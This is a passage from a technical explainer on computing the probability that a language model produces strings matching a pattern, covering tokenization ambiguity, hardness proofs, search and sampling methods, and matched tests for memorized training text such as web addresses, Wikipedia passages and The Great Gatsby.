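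| Urdu | BLOOM | 1.00% | 0.0088 | 1.8 |

A small percentage difference in log-likelihood can mean a large ratio between probabilities. A gap of 0.005 bits per character makes the sum 1.4 times the canonical probability over 100 characters, and 32 times over 1,000. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing average model quality, but they can mislead a tester who wants the probability of one long passage.

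The gap also varies widely between words, which the averages don't show. In Wikipedia text, Chirkova and colleagues found that 90% of words had more than 99.9% of their estimated probability on the canonical form. For 0.7% of words, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic", the canonical form had less than half. A string of common words therefore has almost no gap, but one rare word can account for most of the gap in a string that contains it.

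The most extreme case that Geh and colleagues report is "Hypnopaturist". The canonical form (Hyp, nop, atu, rist) has 0.04% of the probability, and an alternative (Hyp, no, patu, rist) has 99.48%. Unusual formatting can have a similar effect. Vieira and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the canonical form only 2.7% for a passage about the actor Robert Boulter with many odd spaces and line breaks. Three other tokenizations were more likely. A tester who looks for rare surnames or oddly formatted records should therefore check the other tokenizations, even if the average gap for the language is small.

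### Why the exact sum is hard to compute

For a short string, the software can list every tokenization, run the model on each and add up the results. For a long one, it can't save work by computing the sum once at each state of the automaton and reusing it for every path that passes through. That would require the next token's probability to depend only on the position in the string, but a language model's probabilities depend on the exact tokens so far. The text is the same after "Th" as after "T", "h", but the probability of "e" is different, so the software has to follow the two paths separately.

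Geh and colleagues proved that computing the sum for a single string is #P-hard. The class #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many assignments of true or false to a logical formula's variables make the formula true. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any #P-hard problem. Such a method would make every problem in #P, and in the better-known class NP, solvable in polynomial time.

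The proof turns a formula into a string, a vocabulary and a model. In the paper's detailed version, the string has one block "abc" for each variable, and the vocabulary is a, bc, ab, c and d. Splitting a block as a, bc means "true", and splitting it as ab, c means "false", so n variables give 2ⁿ tokenizations, one for each assignment. The string ends with one d for each condition in the formula, and the model gives that d a high probability only if the assignment meets the condition. The most likely tokenization therefore shows whether any assignment meets every condition, which makes finding that tokenization NP-complete. A counting version of the argument gives the result for the sum.

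This theorem concerns the worst case, where the model can have any conditional probabilities, including ones designed to encode a logic problem. It makes a fast, exact method that works for every model and string very unlikely. It doesn't show that the sum is hard to approximate for GPT-2 and an ordinary sentence, where one tokenization may have nearly all the probability. A tester who wants a pattern's total probability over all tokenizations faces this difficulty for each matching string, and should describe the result as an estimate or a bound unless the software listed every sequence.

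### Estimating the sum

The usual estimate comes from importance sampling, which again weights masked samples, this time with a pattern that matches only one string. Sampling is slow because the model has to run once for each token in sequence, while scoring an existing sequence takes only one forward pass.

Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*. They had observed that most of the probability outside the canonical form belongs to sequences that are almost canonical, such as those with one token split in two. Their method first lists all sequences with one such split, then draws more tokenizations at random from the automaton, without repeats and up to a maximum length, and scores the whole set. Drawing 10,000 tokenizations of a 300-letter sentence takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

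Because the set has no duplicates, adding the probabilities of its members to that of the canonical form gives a lower bound on the true sum, and the bound can only rise as the set grows. With 1,000 tokenizations per answer or translation, the method ran 1.4 to 36.5 times faster than importance sampling. In 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and task, the importance-sampling estimate fell below the new bound and was therefore too low. Importance sampling is correct on average, but rare overestimates offset frequent underestimates, so a tester who runs it once will probably get a number that is too small.

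The bound can show that an output is at least as likely as some threshold, but neither the bound nor the top of a ranked list can show that an output is rare.

### When to count one tokenization and when to count all

To find out whether or how often a system will write a string, the tester should count all tokenizations, because users see the text, not the tokens, and ordinary generation software doesn't reject non-canonical sequences. In a ranked list, the tester should add the probabilities of duplicate strings, such as the repeated number in ReLM's phone-number search. Whether the tester counts all tokenizations or only canonical ones can change a conclusion, as it did for ReLM's measurements of gender bias and its counts of extracted insults.

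Models with different tokenizers are also best compared on strings. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that token-level probabilities are not directly comparable when two models divide the same text differently, so it compares probabilities over byte strings instead.

The canonical tokenization is the standard choice for ranking a fixed set of answers, and usually the better one, but Geh and colleagues found useful information in the other tokenizations. On three question-answering tests with three models, an estimate of the probability summed over all tokenizations beat canonical scoring in eight of nine cases, with average gains of 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points per model. However, they had tuned the number of samples, and the gain appeared before the estimate had settled near the canonical probability. The gain seems to come from giving unusual tokenizations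 extra weight, so an accurate sum probably would not produce it.

Later results are less favourable. Pohl and colleagues ranked answers by their non-canonical tokenizations alone, and this did worse than canonical scoring in nearly every setting. On a test of science questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 93.4% with canonical tokenizations and 81.1% with non-canonical ones. Two Llama 2 models did slightly better on medical questions without the canonical form, so non-canonical tokenizations carry some information, but a tester can't rely on them to improve a score.

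The prefix should normally be canonical too, because the tokenizer processes a user's text before it reaches the model. A non-canonical tokenization of the prefix tests robustness instead, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that this robustness varies by language.

A tester who counts only canonical sequences leaves some probability out, so the result is a lower bound on the string's true probability. Preventing the model from writing any other sequences creates a slightly different model, because the software rescales the probabilities of the canonical sequences to sum to one. Vieira and colleagues proved that this model fits real text at least as well as the original, because tokenized training text is always canonical. For the smallest GPT-2 on newspaper text, the log-loss (a measure of prediction error) fell from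 201.0 to 199.1 bits per string with exact rescaling, and to 200.7 with step-by-step masking. Results from the restricted model describe the system people use only if its operator applies the same restriction.

For most patterns, a tester can start with canonical tokenizations and then, for the top matches, add the tokenizations that split one token. If the probabilities barely change, the canonical ones are probably good enough for ranking. If one match's probability rises a lot, the match probably contains a rare word or odd formatting, and the tester should draw more tokenizations of that string until its total probability stops rising.

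## Finding, sampling and summing the matching strings

The token automaton shows which token sequences match the pattern, but it contains no probabilities. Software can combine it with the model to search for likely matches or to draw matches at random. Adding up the probabilities of all the matches is much harder, even if the automaton has only a few dozen states.

### Searching from the likeliest match down

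As in the phone-number query, ReLM's shortest-path search gives each token a weight of −log p and always extends the string with the lowest total weight found so far.

Suppose a pattern allows "cat", "cow" and "dog". The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 as a single token. The other two words begin with the token "c", which has probability 0.6, followed by "at" (0.4) or "ow" (0.3). The model always stops after a complete word. These figures are invented. The queue in the table holds the strings that the search has found but not yet extended or returned.

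| Step | Taken from the queue | Cost | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty string | 0 | adds "c" (0.51) and "dog" (1.20) |
| 2 | c | 0.51 | adds "cat" (1.43) and "cow" (1.71) |
| 3 | dog | 1.20 | returns "dog", probability 0.30 |
| 4 | cat | 1.43 | returns "cat", probability 0.24 |
| 5 | cow | 1.71 | returns "cow", probability 0.18 |

A program that took the most likely token at each step would write "cat" and miss "dog". The search avoids this because it returns a string only when nothing left in the queue is more probable. Each token sequence enters the queue only once, so a text can be returned more than once only if it has several tokenizations.

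The tester can stop the search at any point and still put an upper limit on the probability of each match not yet returned. If the lowest negative log probability (natural log) in the queue is 13.82, none of the remaining token sequences has a probability above one in a million. The queue also gives an upper limit on their combined probability, which is useful in safety tests.

The search's running time depends on how the model spreads its probability. For a pattern that matches ten-digit numbers, with one token per digit, the search finds the most likely number after ten forward passes if the model gives one digit a probability of 0.9 at every step. If all ten digits always have a probability of 0.1, every partial number is more probable than every complete one, so the search has to run the model on all 1.1 billion partial numbers before it returns anything. No known method avoids this problem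 in general. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, proved that finding a model's most likely complete output is NP-hard, even when the only constraint is a fixed length.

### Pruning the search and ordering the prefixes

Top-k decoding makes the search much smaller, because dropping a token also drops everything that could have followed it. Kuchnik and colleagues illustrate this with the four tokenizations of "The" and k = 2. The token T is not among the two most likely first tokens, so the search drops both tokenizations that start with it (T-he and T-h-e). In the ten-digit example, ruling out one value for the first digit removes a billion numbers.

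To save time, a tester should stop the search early and report the cost it had reached, but keep the k that the question calls for. Lowering k would change which strings count as reachable.

A prefix needs special treatment when it is itself a pattern, such as `The ((man)|(woman)) was trained in`. A prefix's probability doesn't count towards the result, so Kuchnik and colleagues first treated every prefix token as having a probability of 1. The search then had to visit every prefix before it could return a match. They now order prefixes by their actual probability, without applying top-k to them, and the first result arrives within tens of seconds.

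This change affects the order of the results. Suppose prefix A has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and continues with a match 10% of the time, while prefix B has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and continues with a match 90% of the time. The search returns the match after A first, because 10⁻⁷ is larger than 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, even though the match after B is nine times as likely given its prefix. To compare continuations across prefixes, a tester can run a separate search for each prefix, or let the search finish and re-sort the results by the probability of the continuation alone.

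### Drawing prefixes evenly

For its bias tests, ReLM draws a prefix at random from a pattern and lets the model write the rest. Every prefix should be equally likely, so that no single wording dominates the result. Walking through the automaton and choosing evenly among the edges at each state makes some prefixes much more likely than others.

Kuchnik and colleagues show the problem with a language of four strings: a, b, bb and bbb. The first edge is either a or b, so choosing evenly between them produces the string a in half of all draws, when the correct share is a quarter.

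Weighting each edge by the number of strings that pass through it solves the problem. One string starts with a and three start with b, so the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. After the first b, the software should stop with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3, because one of the three remaining strings ends there. After bb, it should stop with probability 1/2. The string bb then has probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4, and b and bbb also come to 1/4 each.

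For larger automata, matrix multiplication does the counting. Let A be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the number of edges from state i to state j. Let s be a vector with a 1 for the start state and f a vector with a 1 for every accepting state, with zeros elsewhere. Then

number of strings of length n = sᵀ Aⁿ f

Multiplying f by A once counts, for every state, the ways to finish in exactly one more letter. Multiplying again counts the ways to finish in two, and so on. For the four-string language, the results are:

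| State | f | Af | A²f | A³f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| After b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| After bb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After a or bbb | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top row shows two strings of length 1, one of length 2 and one of length 3. The last column contains all the numbers needed to compute the weights. For example, edge b leads from a state with four possible endings to one with three, so its weight is 3/4.

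The correction made a large difference in ReLM's gender-bias test. ReLM can widen a template to include every string within one character edit, to check whether a result holds despite small typing errors. At each character, one edge keeps the text and many edges change it. Only one change is allowed, so choosing evenly among the edges tends to put it early in the string. Without the correction, 80% of the edits fell in the first six characters of a prefix of about 20. In "The man was trained in", those characters are "The ma", so the test would mostly have measured the effect of errors in "The" and in the word that gives the person's gender. With the correction, the edits were spread roughly evenly.

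The software should count walks on the character automaton, provided that this automaton is deterministic (no state has two edges with the same label). Counting walks on the token automaton would make "The", which has four walks, four times as likely to be sampled as a string with one tokenization.

Loops are another problem because they make the number of walks infinite. Kuchnik and colleagues suggest unrolling them up to the model's maximum length, but most of the strings are then very long. Even for `[a-z]{1,10}`, 96% of the strings have exactly ten letters, so uniform sampling almost never produces a short one. A tester can get a range of lengths by choosing the length first and then drawing a string of that length.

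### Why a small automaton does not make the sum easy

Counting is fast because all strings that reach the same state have the same possible endings, so the software can count those endings once. It can't compute total mass this way because in a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most current language models, the next token's probability depends on all the earlier tokens. The software can't sum one string's tokenizations state by state for the same reason.

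In the phone-number automaton, every number passes through the same state just before its last digit, but the model gives different probabilities for that digit after each of the billion possible nine-digit beginnings. With one token per digit, an exact sum would take about a billion forward passes. A pattern for any text that ends in "love" also needs very few states, but *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) estimates that there are roughly Vᵀ sequences to add up for an output of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V.

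Pachet and Roy proved that computing the total mass of the matching strings exactly is #P-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm for every case is unlikely. They start from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and construct a model that writes m random bits. If the bits make the formula true, the model stops. Otherwise, it writes one more symbol before stopping. The pattern accepts any output of exactly m symbols, so its automaton is a simple chain. The total mass is then the fraction of assignments that make the formula true. For example, if five of the eight assignments to three variables do so, the total is 0.625. Computing the total exactly would therefore reveal the number of successful assignments, and counting those is known to be #P-hard.

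In this construction every output is a single token sequence, so the difficulty remains even if only canonical tokenizations are allowed. It is separate from the difficulty Geh and colleagues found in summing over the tokenizations of one string.

The proof does not rule out estimating the total. If a tester draws 10,000 outputs from any model, the share that match will usually be within one percentage point of the true total. That margin is too wide to be useful when the total is far below 1%, and estimating such small totals is also hard in theory. In Pachet and Roy's construction, the total is zero if no assignment makes the formula true and at least 2⁻ᵐ otherwise. A method that always estimated the total to within a factor of two would therefore determine whether such an assignment exists, which is an NP-complete problem. Real models and patterns may be much easier than this worst case,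 but the tester can't assume that they are.

### Using a simpler model as a stand-in

Researchers have made the sum manageable by replacing the language model with a hidden Markov model, which carries less information forward. It has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step, it moves to a new hidden state with a probability that depends only on the current state, then generates a token with a probability that depends only on the new state. If two texts lead to the same hidden state and the same automaton state, they have the same matching continuations with the same probabilities, so the software can treat them together.

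Zhang and colleagues use this in Ctrl-G, a system for controlling generated text. They train a hidden Markov model on samples from the language model, then fill in a table from the last token back to the first. Let Wₜ(z, s) be the probability that the finished output matches, given that after t tokens the hidden state is z and the automaton state is s. After the last token, W is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 if it isn't. For earlier positions,

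Wₜ(z, s) = Σ P(z′ | z) × P(x | z′) × Wₜ₊₁(z′, s′)

The sum runs over every next hidden state z′ and every token x that the automaton allows, and s′ is the state that x leads to. The whole calculation doesn't require running the language model, and it takes O(nmh²) steps for n tokens, m automaton edges and h hidden states. With 64 tokens, 100 edges and 128 hidden states, that is on the order of 100 million simple operations.

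The table requires a deterministic automaton. In a non-deterministic one, a token can lead from one state to several others, so one sequence may follow several paths. Dang and colleagues show that a similar calculation then weights each sequence by its number of paths. Every pattern has a deterministic automaton, but it may be very large. To check whether the 20th token from the end is a keyword, a non-deterministic automaton needs about 20 states, while a deterministic one needs about a million because it must track which of the last 20 tokens were keywords. Working directly with the smaller automaton is also hard. Rivaud and Pachet (2018), in *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints*, proved that even counting the strings of a given length that a non-deterministic automaton accepts is #P-complete.

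*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) presents an efficient approximation. Its system, NFA-LM, also works backwards from the end, but it stores a random sample of the possible endings for each pair of states. If several paths produce the same ending, NFA-LM keeps only the path that comes first in a fixed order, so it counts the ending once. The user chooses an error limit ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated chance of a match is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the hidden Markov model's true value at every step of an output. The running time grows with the cube of the number of automaton states and the square of the output length.

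Sun and Meel tested NFA-LM on 500 patterns whose non-deterministic automata had up to 50 states. They limited outputs to 64 tokens and used a hidden Markov model with 128 states, trained on samples from Google's Gemma-4-E2B. NFA-LM produced a matching output for all 500 patterns, in 28.5 seconds on average. Ctrl-G, which needed deterministic automata, succeeded on 217 within the 256-second limit. A brute-force calculation finished in time to provide exact values for 232 patterns. NFA-LM's largest error on these was about 0.3%, well below the chosen 10% limit, although they were probably the easier patterns.

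The guarantee for complete outputs is much weaker. For outputs of n tokens, the distance between the approximate and exact distributions is at most nε. Since this distance can never exceed 1, the guarantee is uninformative for outputs of ten tokens or more when ε = 0.1. The small errors in the test suggest that the true distance is far below nε.

As Sun and Meel acknowledge, none of these guarantees covers the difference between the hidden Markov model and the language model, so a total computed from the first may differ from the language model's total. The difference probably matters most for rare outputs, because the hidden Markov model is trained on ordinary samples, which contain few of them. With 128 hidden states, it can also carry at most seven bits from one token to the next, while a random ten-digit number contains about 33. It therefore can't reliably reproduce a phone number from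 earlier in the text, which a language model may do easily.

Using the stand-in only to guide sampling is safer. Dang and colleagues do this with a hidden Markov model and correct the result with the language model's own probabilities. To estimate total mass this way, the tester divides each output's probability under the language model by its probability under the guided sampler, then averages these ratios. If the stand-in were perfect, every ratio would equal the total mass and one sample would be enough. A poor stand-in makes the ratios uneven and the estimate noisy, but the average still approaches the language model's true total as the sample grows if the sampler can produce every match.

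### Diffusion models with independent positions

The sum is also easy to compute at any single step of some diffusion language models. These models start with random noise for the whole text and refine all positions together over many steps. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) uses one called PLAID. At each step, PLAID converts its internal state into a separate set of token probabilities for each position. Given that internal state, the token at one position doesn't affect the others, so the software only has to keep track of the automaton.

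Their example is the pattern `c(a|u)t`, with one token per letter. At the first position, c has a probability of 0.7. At the second, a has 0.3 and u has 0.5, and at the third, t has 0.5. The probability of a match is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.28. For larger patterns, the software builds a matrix for each position, with the probabilities of moving between automaton states, and computes

sᵀ M₁ M₂ … Mₙ f

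This is the formula for counting walks, with probabilities in place of counts.

The result is exact for one internal state at one moment, but it is not the model's total mass, which would require averaging over many complete runs. Even at the last step, a result of 0.28 would not mean that 28% of the texts match, because PLAID as tested takes the most likely token at each position instead of sampling one.

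Kim and colleagues' system, Diffinity, uses the number to steer generation towards a match. Its outputs matched the required pattern 92.9% of the time on 110 natural-language patterns and 68.4% of the time on 70 patterns for JSON, a common data format. Generation slows as the number of transitions in the automaton rises. The smallest automaton in their timing test had 71,735 transitions and increased the time per output from 33.3 to 73.6 seconds.

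### Choosing a method

For an ordinary language model, the choice of method depends on the quantity being estimated and on how common the matches are. In the table, M is the total probability mass of the matching strings.

| Quantity | Method | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four results, for a few hundred strings | score every string | one forward pass per token sequence | exact for the tokenizations scored |
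| Likeliest matches | shortest-path search | a few passes if the model is confident, possibly billions if it isn't | exact ranking of token sequences |
| Evenly drawn prefixes | counting walks | matrix arithmetic, no forward passes | exact |
| Total mass, common matches | sample freely and count matches | about 100/M outputs for a typical error of 10% | unbiased estimate |
| Total mass, rare matches | weighted masked samples, with a stand-in as guide if available | depends on how uneven the weights are | unbiased estimate, but one run may be far too low |
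| Share within the pattern | weighted masked samples | the same | estimate that improves with more samples |

Free sampling is the simplest way to estimate the total probability of the matching strings, and it works well as long as matches are fairly common. If 1% of outputs match, a sample of about 10,000 gives a typical relative error of 10%. If only one output in a million matches, the same accuracy takes about 100 million outputs.

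Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, measured how much weighted sampling helps by estimating the probability that a sentence begun with a given prefix would end after a certain number of tokens, up to 30. With GPT-2 and the same computation, weighted masked samples gave about one-sixth the variance of free sampling. In four smaller models with vocabularies of 29 to 98 symbols, the advantage shrank as the sequences grew longer.

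Another experiment compared weighted sampling with beam search, which follows only the most probable partial strings and adds up the matches it finds. Both methods estimated the probability that a chosen token would first appear at the fourth step. With on the order of 1,000 runs of GPT-2, the median error was 13% for weighted sampling and 82% for beam search. Beam search did badly because GPT-2 spreads its probability over a very large number of sequences.

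In the four smaller models, Boyd and colleagues got the best results by combining search and sampling. The software first searches for likely matches and adds their probabilities exactly, then samples only from the matches the search missed. This should suit patterns like the phone number, where a few filler numbers may have much of the probability and billions of others share the rest. The tester should report the two parts separately, because the first is a guaranteed minimum and the second is an estimate that may have missed some of the probability.

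## Testing whether a model has memorized a text

A string can be likely without being memorized, as the filler phone numbers showed. A model has memorized a passage if the passage was in its training data and the model gives it a much higher probability than similar text it wasn't trained on. ReLM's memorization test didn't make this comparison, but later work on books and Wikipedia articles shows how to make it.

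### The search for web addresses

Kuchnik and colleagues looked for web addresses that GPT-2 XL had memorized. They gave the model the prefix "https://www." and searched for the most likely continuations consisting of a run of letters, digits and a few symbols, followed by a dot and another run that could also contain slashes. A program then requested each page and counted the address as valid if the server returned a status code below 300. Codes in the 200s mean the request succeeded, so this threshold excluded redirects (codes in the 300s) and errors (400 and above).

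For comparison, they sampled random continuations of the same prefix from GPT-2 XL, stopping each after a fixed number of tokens between 1 and 64.

| Method | Attempts that gave a valid address | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| ReLM search | 27% | none |
| Random sampling, up to 8 tokens | 3% or less | over 90% |
| Random sampling, 64 tokens | 25% | 25% |

With 64 tokens, random sampling found valid addresses almost as often as ReLM, but each attempt took 48 times as long. Random sampling worked best with 16 tokens, but ReLM still found valid addresses 15 times as fast.

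Adamson and Song repeated the experiment in 2025 with 1,000 outputs per method instead of 10,000. ReLM was about 10 times as fast as the best random setting. They attribute the smaller advantage to the smaller sample, but they also used different graphics cards and accepted any status code below 400, so redirects counted as valid. The two speed ratios are therefore not strictly comparable, although ReLM was clearly faster in both experiments.

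The output also shows why short random samples do badly. With a limit of four tokens, the first four results were "https://www.lewrock", "https://www.facebook.com" twice, and "https://www.miamiher". The first and last look like the beginnings of real addresses that the limit cut off. GPT-2 may well have been able to finish them, so the low score reflects the token limit at least as much as the model's memory.

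### Why a live page is weak evidence

Kuchnik and colleagues tested GPT-2 on web addresses because requesting a page is an easy and unobtrusive way to check an address. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, so a tester can't look the addresses up there. A successful request shows only that the page exists now. The address may not have been in the training data, and even if it was, the model might have been able to produce it without having seen it there.

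A model could guess the addresses at the top of the list. In the replication, the first three results were pinterest.com, the same address with a slash at the end, and pinterest.com/pin. The tenth to twelfth were the YouTube home page, tripadvisor.com and youtube.com/watch. These addresses were very probably in the training data, since the sites are so popular. But a model that had only seen the name "Tripadvisor" in ordinary prose, and knew that company addresses usually end in ".com", could also produce tripadvisor.com.

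The check can also miss addresses that GPT-2 memorized. If a page has disappeared since OpenAI collected the data, its address counts as invalid even if GPT-2 memorized it. The pattern also leaves out many real addresses. It has no question mark, so it can't match the address of a particular YouTube video, and it allows only one dot after "www.", so it can't match bbc.co.uk.

The speed advantage is even weaker evidence about memorization, because it compares two ways of searching the same model. A model that had memorized ten times as many addresses could give the same ratio. The 27% is the share of live pages among the strings that the search happened to reach, not a share of what GPT-2 memorized, and it includes pinterest.com twice, with and without the slash. The experiment does show that a ranked search is an efficient way to collect candidates. An earlier attack without a target pattern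 had confirmed only 50 addresses in 600,000 attempts, according to Kuchnik and colleagues.

### Comparing training text with unseen text

A sounder test runs the same procedure on text that the tester knows was in the training data and on similar text that was not. The model can't have memorized the unseen text, so its success rate there shows how often it can succeed by prediction alone. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, call this a matched comparison and argue that no claim of memorization is valid without one.

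They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia. The training sample was 5,000 passages from entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ends, and the unseen sample was 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and continued with the most likely token at every step. It reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The researchers used the unseen passages to set the false-positive rate, which was 1.84%. About 24% of the apparent memorization (1.84/7.54) could therefore be ordinary prediction.

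When 50 tokens had to match, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The second figure comes from a single supposedly unseen passage, and the matching text turned out to be in the training data. Longer matches are therefore much stronger evidence of memorization. Addresses such as pinterest.com are only a few tokens long, so a search that returns them has the same weakness as the 10-token test, but no control to measure it.

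Text that a model has definitely not seen is hard to find. New Wikipedia pages often reuse standard wording, and a new book may quote an old one. Such contamination makes the test more conservative, because it raises the success rate on the supposedly unseen text.

A stronger web-address test could follow the same plan with OLMo 2. The tester would take long article addresses from the public training data and collect addresses from the same sites for articles published after the cutoff. The tester would then give the model the first part of each address and compare the probabilities it assigns to the rest.

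### The probability of an exact copy

Taking the likeliest token at every step yields one output, so each passage simply passes or fails. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, point out that this can underestimate what users are able to extract, since most systems choose tokens at random. They proposed using the probability of the exact text instead. In their definition, a passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if a tester who gives the model the first part n times has a probability of at least p of getting the exact rest at least once. If q is the probability of success in one attempt, this means

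1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

Probabilistic extraction is a simple regular-expression query. The prefix is the first part of the passage, usually 50 tokens, and the pattern matches only the next 50 tokens. The tester scores those 50 tokens under top-k decoding with k = 40, which gives their probability, q, in one forward pass. The query needs no end-of-sequence token because the claim is only that the model continues with these 50 tokens, whatever it writes afterwards.

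Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, illustrate the method with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, a model from Meta. They give the probabilities of three continuations:

| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Likeliest token at every step, a near-copy | 0.1477 |
| Exact text of the novel | 0.1431 |
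| Another near-copy | 0.0671 |
| Sum | 0.3579 |

The pass-or-fail test detects no memorization here because the most likely continuation differs slightly from the novel. But the model generates the exact text about once in seven attempts, so it has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts.

### Setting the threshold

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.001, or once in a thousand attempts. A sequence of 50 tokens reaches that threshold only if the geometric mean of the token probabilities is at least 0.87. At least 41 of the 50 tokens must have a probability above one half, which makes them the model's first choice, and models rarely predict unfamiliar prose that well.

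The same threshold would be far too low for short strings. Over 10 tokens, a probability of 0.001 requires an average of only 0.50 per token, which ordinary predictable text can reach. A tester who changes the length therefore has to change the threshold too.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues set the threshold for memorization using passages the model has not seen. Suppose the tester has 5,000 of them and accepts a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The threshold is then the fifth-highest probability among these unseen passages, and a training passage counts as memorized only if its probability is higher. Another unseen passage of the same kind, ranked by probability with the original 5,000, would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places, so its chance of exceeding the threshold would be 5/5,001.

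| Length of text to match | Threshold | Training passages memorized, after subtracting expected false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.95 | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.0000089 | 2.64% |

These results are again for OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia. For 50 tokens, the conventional threshold of 0.001 is over a hundred times stricter than this false-positive rate requires. For 10 tokens, the same threshold would misclassify many ordinary predictions as memorization.

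The guarantee holds for one passage at a time and only if the two groups are alike. Someone who tests 5,000 passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1% should expect about five false positives even if the model has memorized none of them. The number of unseen passages also limits how strict the test can be. With 5,000 of them, the false-positive rate can't be set below 1/5,001, or about 0.02%.

### Counting near-copies

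A missing comma hardly matters to a copyright or privacy complaint, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measure the total probability of all continuations close to the original. They define closeness by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and allow up to five edits in 50 tokens. Adding the probabilities of the three continuations in the *Gatsby* example already gives a total of at least 0.3579, two and a half times the probability of the exact text.

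The set of near-copies is finite, so a regular expression could describe it, and the automaton would be small. If the only edits are replacements, the automaton only has to track the position in the text and the number of changes so far, so 306 states (51 positions times 6 counts) are enough for up to five changes in 50 tokens. ReLM's one-character edits work similarly, and a user can apply them repeatedly to allow more changes. Kuchnik and colleagues suggested these edits for text that a model has only partly memorized, but used them only in their tests of bias and insults.

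A small automaton doesn't make the total easy to compute, however. Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With at most two replacements in 50 tokens, the number of near-copies is

1 + 50 × 31,999 + 1,225 × 31,999² ≈ 1.25 × 10¹²

where 1,225 is the number of ways to choose two positions out of 50. Allowing insertions and deletions, or more edits, makes the set larger still. Nearly all of these strings are absurd, such as the original with "jazz" in place of "the", and contribute almost nothing to the total. The difficulty is to find the few that matter without scoring the rest.

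Random sampling doesn't require a list of near-copies, but it needs many attempts. If the near-copies have a total probability of 0.01, a tester needs 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and 2,995 if the total is at the threshold of 0.001. Estimating the total to within about 10% at that threshold takes roughly 100,000 samples per passage, so a study of 10,000 passages would need up to a billion.

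### A guaranteed lower bound from beam search

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead search for the likeliest continuations and add up those that are close enough to the original. Their method, decoding-constrained beam search, works as follows with top-k decoding at k = 40:

1. Run the model on the prefix and keep the 20 likeliest first tokens.
2. Extend each of the 20 partial texts with each of its 40 allowed tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and keep the 20 most probable.
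3. Repeat this until the texts have 50 tokens, but keep all 800 candidates at the last step.
4. Discard every candidate more than five edits from the original, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

Like the sum over sampled tokenizations of a single string, this sum is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped other near-copies. It is the same every time the search is run, whereas a sampling estimate can vary.

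The search takes about as much computation as 20 random samples. The model processes 1,030 tokens per passage, compared with 100 for scoring the exact text and 4.9 million for 100,000 samples. In the *Gatsby* example, the lower bound on the probability that Llama 1 13B reproduces the passage with at most five small changes is 0.716, compared with a probability of one in seven for the exact text.

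Beam search did poorly in Boyd and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-2 spread its probability widely, but a model concentrates its probability when it has memorized a text. A continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 must follow the model's first choice at nearly every step, so it tends to stay among the 20 most probable candidates, which the search keeps. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues prove that the search is certain to keep a text if the probability of the text so far remains above 1/21, or about 5%, at every step. To displace it, 20 other candidates would need to be at least as probable, and the 21 probabilities would then add up to more than one.

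The guarantee doesn't cover less probable texts, but the method can still work well for them. For one *Gatsby* passage and Llama 2 7B, the lower bound was about 0.01, which was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 random samples.

The search can also drop a partial text as soon as it can no longer end within five edits of the original, which makes room for others that can. In the researchers' tests, this version usually ran faster and gave a higher bound. But the tester has to define closeness in advance, while the basic version produces a list that the tester can filter in several ways afterwards.

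### Results by model and type of text

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data. The table gives the percentage of passages that count as extracted under four criteria.

| Criterion | Exact copy | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation with the likeliest token at every step | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

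The broadest criterion finds more than four times as many passages as the strictest. The rates on 5,000 newer Wikipedia articles stayed near zero, so the increase does not come simply from a looser test passing everything.

Model size mattered much more for *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 2 7B yielded 240 of 13,390 passages from the novel, the 13B model 535, and the 70B model 4,324, or 32%. These passages overlap heavily because a new one starts every 20 characters, so a single memorized page accounts for many of them. A low result for a small model is a poor guide to how much a larger model in the same family has memorized.

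For the 70B model, 1,606 of the passages passed only because of near-copies. In 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero because the model could not produce it at k = 40. That zero could falsely reassure a reader, since the near-copies of the 1,606 passages had an average total probability of 0.086. The differences from the book were often trivial. One near-copy, with a probability of 0.777, differed only by a space after a dash.

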